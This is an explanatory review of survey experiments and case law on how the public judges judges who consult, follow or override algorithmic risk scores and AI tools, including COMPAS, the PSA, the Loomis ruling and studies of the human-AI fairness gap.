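# How the public judges judges who consult, follow or override algorithmic advice

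## Algorithmic advice in court and how reactions to it are measured

Algorithmic advice is a score, recommendation or draft that software gives a judge, who is free to reject it. The oldest kind is the risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see these scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole, mostly in the United States, and some judges now also use generative AI for research and drafting. The ruling is legally the judge's own, but members of the public may not see it that way. People who learn that a judge consulted a computer may think the ruling less fair, or may blame the judge either more or less when it turns out badly. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have tested these reactions, mostly with survey experiments.

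### What the judge receives

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) needs little information to produce a score. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it to help judges decide whether to release people, still presumed innocent, in the weeks or months between arrest and trial. Its makers used about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that trains courts to use the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide.

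The PSA uses nine facts of the kind kept in court and police records: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, pending charges, earlier convictions of various kinds, missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists which facts count toward which outcome. Four are used to estimate the likelihood that the person will fail to appear in court, seven the likelihood of a new arrest, and five the likelihood of a new violent arrest. Each fact carries a fixed number of points, and a public table converts the totals for missed court and new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, with lower scores better for the defendant. The total for violent arrest becomes a flag that is either present or absent.

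This output predicts what a person is likely to do, but it is not a recommendation to release or detain them. To turn the prediction into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of that cut-off normative, not empirical.

APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes how local judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and others draw up a grid for the PSA that matches each pair of scores to a presumptive level of release, from no extra conditions to close monitoring. The grid leaves out detention because the law determines who is eligible for it and the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. According to the guide, a defendant with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very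 low and be matched to a lenient level, so many jurisdictions add instructions for such cases.

The company Northpointe, now Equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) for corrections officials who place and supervise offenders, and courts later began using it at sentencing. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016) describes a test of 137 questions on matters such as criminal history, employment, education, social life and drug use. The judge receives a chart with three bars, which rate pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the weights used to calculate these scores as a trade secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize attempts to reconstruct the weights, which suggest that the method is close to a simple weighted sum.

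Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who went on to fail on pretrial release than to a random person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The tools therefore predict better than chance but still err often, and a judge who always followed them would sometimes release people who go on to commit crimes.

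The same review uses a simple model to explain why a judge might depart from the advice. The machine predicts *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts. The judge predicts *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is what the judge notices but the record omits, such as remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The judge then makes a decision, which may also reflect aims that no risk score addresses, such as deterrence or retribution. A judge who overrides a score may therefore be acting on *U* or on *ε*, and people watching in court cannot easily tell which.

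Experimenters often present predictions as recommendations. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used real COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and labeled scores of 1 to 5 "grant bail" and 6 to 10 "deny bail." This produces simple scenarios in which a judge either follows the advice or does not. But it also turns the score into advice on detention, which the PSA, for example, does not give, and a real judge who releases a defendant with a score of 7 has not necessarily overridden a recommendation.

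### How far a judge may lean on a score

The best-known American ruling on what a judge may do with such a number is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS bar charts showing high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the charts, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of extended supervision.

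Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret and could not be checked, because it relied on group statistics when he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and because it took his sex into account. The justices rejected these arguments but limited how judges may use the score. A sentencing judge may consider it, for instance, to divert a low-risk offender from prison or to set the terms of supervision, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, among them that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and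 not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stated the rule more briefly in a concurrence: a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to enforce. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, as saying that, other things equal, a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely, whatever instructions judges receive. Outside observers have even more trouble telling whether a judge relied on a score, because they have only the score, the ruling and the judge's word on how the two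 connect.

Researchers who study public reactions compare four arrangements: the judge decides alone, the judge consults algorithmic advice and follows it, the judge consults it and overrides it, or the machine decides alone. Procedures in which a human consults an algorithmic recommendation but keeps final authority are called hybrid. Courts do not let a machine decide bail or sentencing alone, but experiments include this case because researchers otherwise could not tell whether people object to the tool or to the absence of a human.

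Following and overriding are less tidy than they sound. A judge who reached the same conclusion unaided, as the one in *Loomis* claimed to have done, leaves the same record as a judge who simply deferred. Overriding can mean releasing someone against the advice or detaining someone against it, and the mistakes differ in how visible they are. If the released person commits a robbery, it may be on the evening news. If the detained person would have behaved perfectly well at home, nobody ever finds out. (How often real judges depart from the advice is a separate matter, though the rates are high.)

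### Turning reactions into numbers

Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to rate what they read. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) describes a typical experiment with 1,800 American adults, half of whom read about bail and half about sentencing. Depending on the version, the judge relied fully on personal expertise, used both an AI tool and expertise, or relied fully on the tool. Because the versions were assigned at random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference between their average ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the story.

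Each participant in that study read a single version. Lima and colleagues showed every participant a whole set of cases, so they could compare each person's answers across cases. This design needs fewer participants, but it lets them see what the researcher is varying, and some may adjust their answers to look consistent. In both designs, participants have nothing at stake and are reacting to a short text about a stranger, so their ratings are best read as first impressions.

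The ratings themselves usually run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Fine and colleagues averaged four such answers into a score for procedural justice. It came to 3.44 for the judge who used expertise alone and 3.35 for the judge who also used the tool. Whether 0.09 points is a lot depends on how much people differ from one another anyway, so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread:

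*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviations here were 0.47 and 0.48, which makes *d* about 0.19. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At this effect size, if one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the expertise story would give the higher rating about 55 times in 100. The gap was still statistically significant. With around 600 people per version, a study can detect differences that few people would notice in conversation, so a significant difference can still be small.

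The questions researchers ask matter as much as the people they ask. The judge who relied fully on the tool scored 3.21 on procedural justice, about 0.43 standard deviations below the judge who relied on expertise. When the same participants described what they had read by picking words from a list of positive, neutral and negative ones, the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations. The procedural justice gap was probably smaller because three of the four questions in that score concerned judges in general, and one story about one judge will not do much to change a person's view of the whole profession.

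Procedural justice, which that score is meant to measure, is the perceived fairness of the way a judge reached a decision, apart from the result. People who lose a case can still find the procedure fair if they had a say and the judge seemed unbiased and well informed. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a judge or court has the right to decide and deserves to be obeyed. Questionnaires tend to blur the two ideas. For example, the legitimacy scale that Fine and colleagues used includes the statement that judges are "fair and impartial," which would fit equally well on a fairness scale.

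Causal responsibility describes whether someone's act led to an outcome, while blame and credit are moral disapproval and approval of the person for that outcome. Lima and colleagues measured them separately, with one statement that the agent's decision led to the result and others that the agent should be blamed or praised for it. Someone can be causally responsible for an outcome without being blamed for it. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on good evidence has helped to cause whatever the defendant does next, but most people would want to know more before blaming the judge.

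### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents a path model of the information people use to justify blame and the order in which they normally look for it. The paper distinguishes blame from anger, which can be directed at the weather, and from judgments of wrongness, which apply to acts. Blame is directed at a person and needs a justification. Someone can say that an act is just wrong without giving a reason, but it sounds odd to say that a man deserves blame and then decline to say why.

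Suppose a judge releases a defendant, who then robs a shop. In the model, an observer first notices that someone has broken a norm, then asks whether a person caused the event. If nobody did, the observer may be upset but has no one to blame. The robber caused the robbery, but the judge also played a part, and even a modest causal role is enough for the observer to ask whether the person acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons, which may justify it or make it worse. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event and whether the person could have, which includes being able to foresee it. The observer blames the person for an unintended harm only if both are true.

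The judge did not intend the robbery, but protecting the public is part of the job, so blame depends largely on whether the judge could have foreseen it. A high risk score looks like a warning that the judge ignored, and a low one looks like an excuse. An observer might instead focus on the release, which the judge did intend. Blame then depends on the judge's reasons, including whether "the tool advised it" counts as a reason at all. The model does not specify which of the two events an observer will focus on.

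Some steps of the model have more support than others. Many studies show that people blame intentional violations more than accidental ones, and blame more when the harm was foreseeable. Malle and colleagues concede that direct evidence for the obligation step is sparse, since most experiments use stories in which the duty is clear. The model also begins with a broken norm, so it doesn't explain how people assign credit when things go well.

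Other psychologists dispute the order of events. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people spontaneously react to a harmful event as good or bad, and that a bad reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that favors blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other. Suppose people read two stories in which a judge ignores equally reliable warnings, one from a probation officer and the other from software. If people follow the path model, they should blame the judge differently only if they see a difference in one of the steps, such as how foreseeable the crime was. If Alicke is right, a reader who dislikes the idea of software in court may blame the judge first and then decide that the crime was foreseeable.

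## Whether consulting an algorithm lowers a judge's standing

The path model of blame starts with a broken norm, which in court usually means harm that followed a ruling. But a judge's standing can suffer earlier, as soon as people hear that software played a part. Survey evidence suggests that the loss is small when the judge treats a tool as one input among several and larger when the judge defers to it completely. The loss may also depend on what the software did, and on whether people compare the judge with one who had no help or one who had help from another person.

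### Using a tool and deferring to it

Fine and colleagues ran their experiment in two rounds on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The first 900 participants read about bail and the next 900 about sentencing. Each round had about 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 300 White adults. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it means the overall averages do not describe the American public. Participants read a summary of what judges do, then one of the three stories, about a judge who relied on expertise, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. A human judge issues the ruling in all three stories, so none is about a machine deciding alone.

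Participants then picked words to describe what they had read and rated legitimacy and procedural justice. These are the averages:

| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI tool | AI tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Word choice (positive minus negative words) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Every step down in the table is statistically significant. The steps in the first two rows are still small, and dividing them by the standard deviation shows how small. For legitimacy, the standard deviations were 0.41 for expertise, 0.40 for expertise with AI and 0.47 for AI alone. Pooling the two groups in each comparison gives:

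Expertise against expertise and AI: *d* = (3.32 − 3.24) / 0.405 ≈ 0.20

Expertise against AI alone: *d* = (3.32 − 3.14) / 0.441 ≈ 0.41

The effects on procedural justice are nearly the same. Adding an AI tool to the judge's own expertise lowers ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations on either scale, and relying on the tool completely lowers them by about 0.4. Even with the larger gap, a randomly chosen reader of the expertise story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the AI story only about 61 times in 100.

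The differences are larger in the word scores, where the mixed judge loses about 0.4 standard deviations and the judge who relied fully on AI loses about 1.2. Fine and colleagues' test statistics imply that the story people read accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in their answers on each of the two scales and about 21 percent of the variation in their word choice.

Part of the reason is that three of the four procedural justice questions are about judges in general. If the answers to those three did not change, the fourth, about how fair this judge's process was, must have changed four times as much as the average did, by 0.92 points on a five-point scale for full reliance and 0.36 for the mixed judge. Fine and colleagues report only the combined score, so this is a guess, but it would bring the two kinds of measure much closer together.

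The word scores probably come closer to what people thought of this particular judge, but they may exaggerate how hostile people were. Participants chose from a list of words such as "honesty," "procedure" and "biased," and one of the researchers scored each choice as 1, 0 or −1 and added up the scores. Some of the positive words suit a person better than a program, so a reader may leave out "honesty" for a judge who simply adopted a computer's answer because the word doesn't seem to apply. The judge's score then falls even though the reader thinks nobody was dishonest.

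Readers also disagreed more about the judges who used AI. The standard deviation was 3.17 for the judge who used expertise, 4.78 for the mixed judge and 5.80 for the judge who relied on AI. The average for the judge who relied on AI was only 1.41, so with a spread that wide, many readers must have picked more negative words than positive ones, while many others still described the judge favorably.

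The gaps were also somewhat larger for sentencing than for bail. The mixed judge scored 1.16 points below the expert judge on bail and 2.07 points below on sentencing, and the judge who relied fully on the algorithm scored 4.89 and 6.60 points below. People may think sentencing leaves more for a human to weigh because it involves punishment as well as prediction. But participants were recruited separately for bail and sentencing, not randomly assigned, and neither the legitimacy scale nor the procedural justice scale showed reliably larger gaps for sentencing. On those two scales, Black participants on average rated judges slightly higher than White and Hispanic participants did.

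*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Trial Courts* (Zellner, 2025), an undergraduate honors thesis, reports a similar pattern in a survey experiment with 519 Americans. Public approval was significantly lower for a hypothetical judge who used an AI sentencing tool than for one who did not, but only some ratings of the court's legitimacy and procedural fairness fell. One would expect this if a story about one judge changes opinions of that judge more easily than opinions of courts.

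Neither result is much evidence about how the public judges following or overriding advice. In Fine and colleagues' mixed story, the judge consults the tool and also uses expertise, but readers do not learn whether the two agreed. Some may picture a judge whose own view the software confirmed, and others a judge who rejected the software's answer. The 0.2 standard deviations are an average over whatever readers imagined. The experiment measures how people react to different degrees of reliance. Readers might rate a judge who consults a tool and then overrides it higher or lower than that average suggests.

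Some participants' comments help explain why the degree matters. One accepted AI in bail decisions as long as judges' "own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings," and another wanted it to guide judges without becoming the basis of the final decision. Others doubted that software could take mitigating circumstances into account, or worried that it would learn from earlier cases that judges had decided wrongly. Fine and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the comments into themes and checked the result against the originals. They did not count how many people held each view, so the comments illustrate the reasoning behind the ratings but do not show how common each view was.

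### Which part of the work the software does

A judge could use software to search for precedents, predict whether a defendant will reoffend, recommend a sentence or write up the ruling. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked whether people care which of these tasks the software does. They divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out, which includes writing it up. For each stage, 269 people in Lithuania picked which of five levels of automation, from none to full, "would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases." Everyone answered the same four questions, so this was a survey and not an experiment.

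In gathering information, for example, a computer at the low level collects and displays material and offers ways to filter it. At the intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant. At the high level it decides what to put first, and at the full level it does all of this without showing the judge anything.

For gathering information, about 40 percent of respondents chose the intermediate level. Only 17 to 21 percent did so for each of the other stages, where the low level was the most popular answer. Barysė and Sarel estimated the differences with a regression that treats gathering information as the baseline:

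*Level* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · *Analysis* + *β*₂ · *Selection* + *β*₃ · *Implementation* + error

Each of the three named variables equals 1 when the answer concerns that stage and 0 otherwise, so each coefficient is the difference in preferred level from the baseline. The estimates were −0.50 for analysis, −0.56 for choosing a decision and −0.52 for carrying it out. People wanted about half a level less automation in each of these later stages, which did not differ reliably from one another.

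Respondents who chose "low" automation were accepting a modest version of the hybrid procedure rather than rejecting risk scores. In the analysis stage, where risk scores belong, "low" means that the computer makes predictions and the human is responsible for interpreting them, which is close to what a judge does with a PSA or COMPAS score. In choosing a decision, it means that the judge and the computer both rank the options and the judge's ranking takes priority.

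The half-level gap is also hard to interpret because the same level means different things at different stages. For gathering information, the intermediate level is a program that highlights passages. For carrying out a decision, it is a program that acts unless the judge vetoes it within a limited time. A person equally comfortable with computers at every stage could still choose a lower level for the last one because the same level is more drastic there.

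Barysė and Sarel suggest two reasons why people might prefer algorithmic help with gathering information. Most people use search engines every day, so they may already trust software to find things. They may also suspect that a judge who forms an early opinion will look only for material that supports it, and that a program might search more evenly. The survey tested neither explanation.

Lawyers, about a fifth of the sample, wanted still less automation in carrying out decisions. The extra gap was 0.29 of a level (standard error 0.15), which is only just large enough to distinguish from chance, and it depends on about 50 people. If it is real, it could come from lawyers' experience in court or, as Barysė and Sarel also suggest, from a wish to protect their paid work. The result is weak evidence about AI drafts in particular. This stage includes writing up a ruling, but the levels describe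 how far a computer may execute a decision without a human, and the survey took place in May and June 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Barysė and Sarel recruited through a legal news site, university emails, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and more than half of the respondents had been to court in some role, so they are unlikely to be typical Lithuanians. They were asked about the fairness of the verdict, whereas Fine and colleagues asked about the fairness of the process. Someone may think that software makes verdicts more accurate and still dislike a judge reading its recommendations. The study is most useful for interpreting other experiments, because a story that mentions "an AI tool" without saying what the tool does leaves readers to fill in a detail that may affect their answers.

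### An AI clerk compared with a human clerk

Law clerks research the law for judges and often help write their opinions, and people do not usually think that this makes a ruling less the judge's own. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *The rule of law or the rule of robots?*, asked whether it matters if the clerk is a computer program. They ran their experiment in Kenya, where courts face a backlog of about 500,000 cases and judicial authorities have shown interest in new technology. The 2,246 participants, who answered in English or Swahili, matched the national population by age, gender and region.

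Each participant read four short cases in which someone broke the wording of a rule but not its purpose, or the reverse. In one, a rule meant to prevent injuries to shoppers forbids riding a bodaboda (a motorcycle or bicycle taxi) in a shopping mall. Martin sees a violent attack inside a mall and rides his bodaboda in to stop it. The court then decides that he violated the rule, or that he did not, "guided by legal research performed by" either a legal researcher or a special computer program. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate. The study randomly assigned each participant to read about the human or the program, and randomly varied whether the ruling in each case followed the rule's text or its purpose.

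Courts that used the program scored 3.49 and courts that used the human researcher scored 3.51. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = .563), but failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. Flanagan and colleagues therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the results were about 25 times more likely if the source of the research made no difference than if it did. They had registered their prediction of no difference before analyzing the data, so they could not have chosen it to fit the results.

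What the court decided mattered more. Rulings that followed the purpose of the rule scored 3.59 on average and rulings that followed its text scored 3.40, a gap almost ten times as large as the one between the program and the human. In the bodaboda case, however, people preferred the ruling that followed the text, which found that Martin had broken the rule. The program scored 0.12 points lower than the human in one of the four cases, about sleeping in a train station. One difference of this size among four cases is not surprising, and it doesn't change the overall picture.

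Flanagan and colleagues had reasons to expect this. Earlier research suggested that people who object to algorithms making decisions may still prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and a clerk only advises, while the judge remains responsible for saying what the law means. They also point out that busy judges' chambers sometimes rely, without saying so, on Wikipedia articles by anonymous editors, and that a program able to pass the bar exam seems a better source than an unknown person who may have no legal training. Critics might answer that nobody can see how a language model reached its analysis, and that it has no job or reputation to lose if it is wrong. The experiment did not test how much the first objection matters to the public, and its short vignettes gave participants little reason to think of either.

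The result seems to conflict with Fine and colleagues' finding that judges lose some legitimacy by using AI, but the two experiments make different comparisons. Fine and colleagues compared a judge who used AI with one who used only expertise, and did not include a judge who relied on a human adviser such as a probation officer. Flanagan and colleagues compared AI help with human help, and did not include a court that worked alone. If people rate any judge who relies on someone else's analysis a little lower, whether a person or a program provides it, then Fine and colleagues would find a penalty for AI, Flanagan and colleagues would find no difference between the program and the researcher, and both results would be correct. An experiment with all three versions (a judge alone, a judge with a human adviser and a judge with software) could test this.

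Other explanations are possible. The Kenyan program explained the law, while the American tool helped decide whether to jail someone or for how long, and people may be more protective of the second kind of judgment. The phrase "special computer program" may also sound less alarming than "AI." And Kenyans who have waited years for a hearing may care less than Americans about where the judge's research came from. I give the most weight to the missing comparisons, because they can explain the different results even if attitudes in the two countries are the same.

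### Whether judges' trust in AI spreads to the public

Courts that want the public to accept AI might hope that judges can vouch for it. Fine and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much trust they believed judges had in them. The two answers rose together. For White participants, the regression gives:

*Own trust* = 1.38 + 0.38 × *trust attributed to judges*

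Predicted trust was 2.14 for someone who put judges' trust at 2 and 2.90 for someone who put it at 4. The slope was steeper for Black participants, at about 0.65. The full model, which includes race, explained about a quarter of the variation in people's trust. Two of the three researchers had earlier found a similar but weaker link in a survey of 150 people.

Fine and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that judges' trust in AI influences the public's, and that judges' endorsement therefore matters for acceptance. Nobody told participants what judges think, so they had to guess, and people who know little about a group's opinions often assume that the group agrees with them. A participant who likes AI may suppose that sensible judges like it too. In that case, the participant's own trust shapes the trust they attribute to judges, and an endorsement from judges would change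 nothing. A third factor could also affect both answers. For example, someone who has read articles about biased risk scores may distrust the tools and expect judges to distrust them too.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that American federal judges are equally divided between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary, so judges' real opinions would give people little guidance.

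One result of the experiment suggests that endorsement could backfire. Relying fully on a tool shows a great deal of trust in it, and the judge who did so got the lowest ratings of the three. Readers of that story may still have come to trust the tool more, but the regression can't show this because it leaves out which story each person read. To find out whether judges' trust in a tool makes the public trust it more, researchers would have to tell one randomly chosen group that judges trust a particular tool and another that judges doubt it, then ask both groups what they think of the tool and the judges.

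## Whether a human with the last word restores trust

Fine and colleagues had a human judge issue every ruling, so their experiment cannot show how much the public values a human's presence. Researchers can measure this by comparing how people rate the decision in the same case when a machine decides alone and when a human does. People usually rate the machine's decision as less fair, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. If a judge with the last word restores trust, most of the gap should disappear when a judge reviews the machine's advice.

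### Judges without humans

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, measured the gap with stories about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In one, John seeks a refund in arbitration for a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces five to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter because a teller died of a heart attack after he waved a gun at her during a bank robbery. John gets no refund, no bail and the longest possible sentence.

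The first experiment had 1,710 participants, recruited to match the American population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which three details varied at random: whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could trace or was too complex to describe in simple terms. The stories made the human and the algorithm sound equally capable. In the bail case, the judge was very experienced, the algorithm used advanced statistical techniques, and each could predict John's behavior "to a very high degree of accuracy."

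Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average. When the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people, the gap was 0.578 points. The standard deviation, which allows a comparison with other studies, follows from the standard error of the gap when the two groups are about the same size:

*standard deviation* ≈ *standard error* × √*N* / 2

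For the second experiment, this gives a standard deviation of 0.050 × √5,010 / 2 ≈ 1.77, so the gap is about 0.33 standard deviations. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations for the first experiment, so both gaps are fairly small.

In the first experiment, the gap between ratings of the human and the machine was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This order fits the expectation that people mind a machine more when the stakes are higher or the question is a moral one, but differences this small between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The kind of proceeding mattered more than who ran it. Participants rated the human arbitrator in the refund case more than a full point lower than the human judge in either criminal case.

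A hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. Both effects were about as large for the algorithm as for the human. This is surprising for the hearing, because John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words. About one participant in five misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the hearing's effect on people who read carefully may be somewhat larger.

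Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that a court could make up for using an algorithm by adding features such as a hearing or easy-to-follow reasoning, which they call algorithmic offsetting. In the regression for their second experiment, the judge scored 4.59 and the algorithm 4.08 when there was no hearing. A hearing raised the algorithm's score to 4.30, closing a little less than half the gap. Making the algorithm's reasoning easy to follow closed about half of the corresponding gap. If the two gains add up, an algorithm with both features would score about as well as a judge with neither.

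The comparison favors the algorithm, however, because the judge in it holds no hearing and gives no traceable reasons. A judge who holds a hearing scores 4.95, about 0.65 points more than an algorithm that holds one. Offsetting is therefore most relevant to cases that humans now decide on paper. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that machines might make hearings cheap enough to offer in such cases.

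They also examined why people prefer the human. Besides fairness, participants rated how accurate the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had been able to speak. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect each belief explains, perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap and thoroughness for 27.3 percent, but understanding accounted for only 12.0 percent and the chance to speak for 2.0 percent.

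If that is right, people object to machine judges mostly because they expect worse decisions, and better evidence of accuracy could shrink the gap. But the researchers randomly assigned only the decision-maker, so their analysis has to assume that nothing else affects both participants' beliefs and their fairness ratings. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this a strong assumption that no data can verify. Participants also rated fairness first, so someone who had just called a procedure unfair may have rated its accuracy lower to be consistent. The analysis would then wrongly treat the low accuracy rating as a cause of the low fairness rating.

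### How much the human does

Nobody in those experiments read about a judge who used an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, studied decision-makers who do, though outside the courts. Their 1,598 participants, recruited from an American site for paid online tasks, each read about three public decisions: which parts of a city are at risk of violent crime, which applicants a school should admit, and where a country should settle refugees so that they find work. Participants did not learn the outcome of any case. Each read about only one of four procedures, which was the same in all three settings.

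In two of the procedures, a human consulted a computer's prediction and had the final say. With high involvement, the human always analyzed the case as well. With low involvement, the human usually relied on the computer alone and only sometimes did a separate analysis. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
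| Computer and human, high involvement | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Computer and human, low involvement | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer alone, no human can override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated high involvement as the fairest procedure, ahead of a human working alone, and full automation as the least fair. They did not reliably distinguish a human working alone from one who usually went along with the computer (*p* = .168). The effects are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 when checking how small a difference their study could detect. On that assumption, high involvement scored about 0.2 standard deviations above the human alone, and full automation about 0.16 below. All four procedures scored above the middle of the scale, so people did not reject even full automation outright.

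Perceived accuracy explains part of this pattern. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach estimated two equations for each comparison with the human alone, which in simplified form are:

*Accuracy* = *a*₀ + *a* · *T* + error

*Fairness* = *b*₀ + *b* · *T* + *c* · *Accuracy* + error

*T* is 1 for the procedure in question and 0 for the human alone. The product *a* · *c* is the part of the effect explained by beliefs about accuracy, and *b* is the rest. For high involvement, beliefs about accuracy explain a considerable share of the effect. People seem to think two analyses are more accurate than one, and once the regression holds perceived accuracy constant, the fairness advantage is only marginally significant (*p* = .063).

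In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, people rated full automation less fair than a human decision, even though they thought the computer was about as accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that expected mistakes don't explain the gap, and they mention earlier research suggesting that people may feel it violates their dignity when a program processes them as a data point. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, by contrast, traced nearly a third of the fairness gap to perceived accuracy. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither is firm because both studies asked about accuracy after fairness.

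The low-involvement procedure most closely resembles a judge who rubber-stamps a risk score. People thought it slightly more accurate than a human alone and rated it about equally fair. Controlling for perceived accuracy, they rated it slightly less fair than the human alone, though this difference is also only marginally significant (*p* = .067). People may slightly dislike the limited human review but accept it because they expect the computer to be right.

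None of the three settings is a court, and the differences could matter. No one argues a case before a police department choosing where to send its patrols, and a school board does not have to give the kind of reasons a judge must. The policing story, the closest to criminal justice, got lower ratings overall, and people also thought less of human decisions there. The participants were 63 percent men, and close to 80 percent had a four-year or professional degree. Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, so a sample more balanced by gender might have given lower ratings.

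### A judge who reviews the recommendation

The two research teams then worked together to test hybrid court procedures. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of a talk by Hermstrüwer, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the judge's review was either thorough or brief, both in the hybrid courts and in the courts without an algorithm.

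Varying the review in both kinds of court is useful because people may simply dislike hasty judges. If only the hybrid judges had been brief, a low rating for them could have been a reaction to their haste or to the algorithm. This design lets the researchers compare a hasty judge who has a recommendation with one who has none.

As in the earlier experiments, people rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's. The hybrid procedure eliminated this gap, even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation. But high involvement by the judge did not make the hybrid seem fairer than a human alone, whereas high human involvement had done so in the policing, school and refugee stories.

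It isn't obvious why a brief review is enough. Part of the reason may be that some people expect two analyses to be more accurate than one, even if the second is short. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people disliked full automation for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the judge presumably adds something besides error-checking. For example, a judge can notice that a case is unusual, and a defendant can complain about a judge. People may also want someone to answer for the result, whether or not that person looked closely.

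Some earlier evidence suggested that the public doesn't mind judges using algorithms. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 study by the law professor Ric Simmons in which 600 participants rated bail decisions as equally fair whether or not the judge had help from a "computer program." Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite the same study as showing that people are skeptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. Both descriptions could be accurate if people distrusted the tool but didn't think it made the procedure less fair. A study of that size could also have missed a small drop in perceived fairness.

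The hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier summaries of the research describe the racial difference in other ways. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which covers one experiment with more than 4,800 observations, reports that the gap between machine and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White participants. The University of Hong Kong summary, which covers two experiments, reports that Black participants rated the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did.

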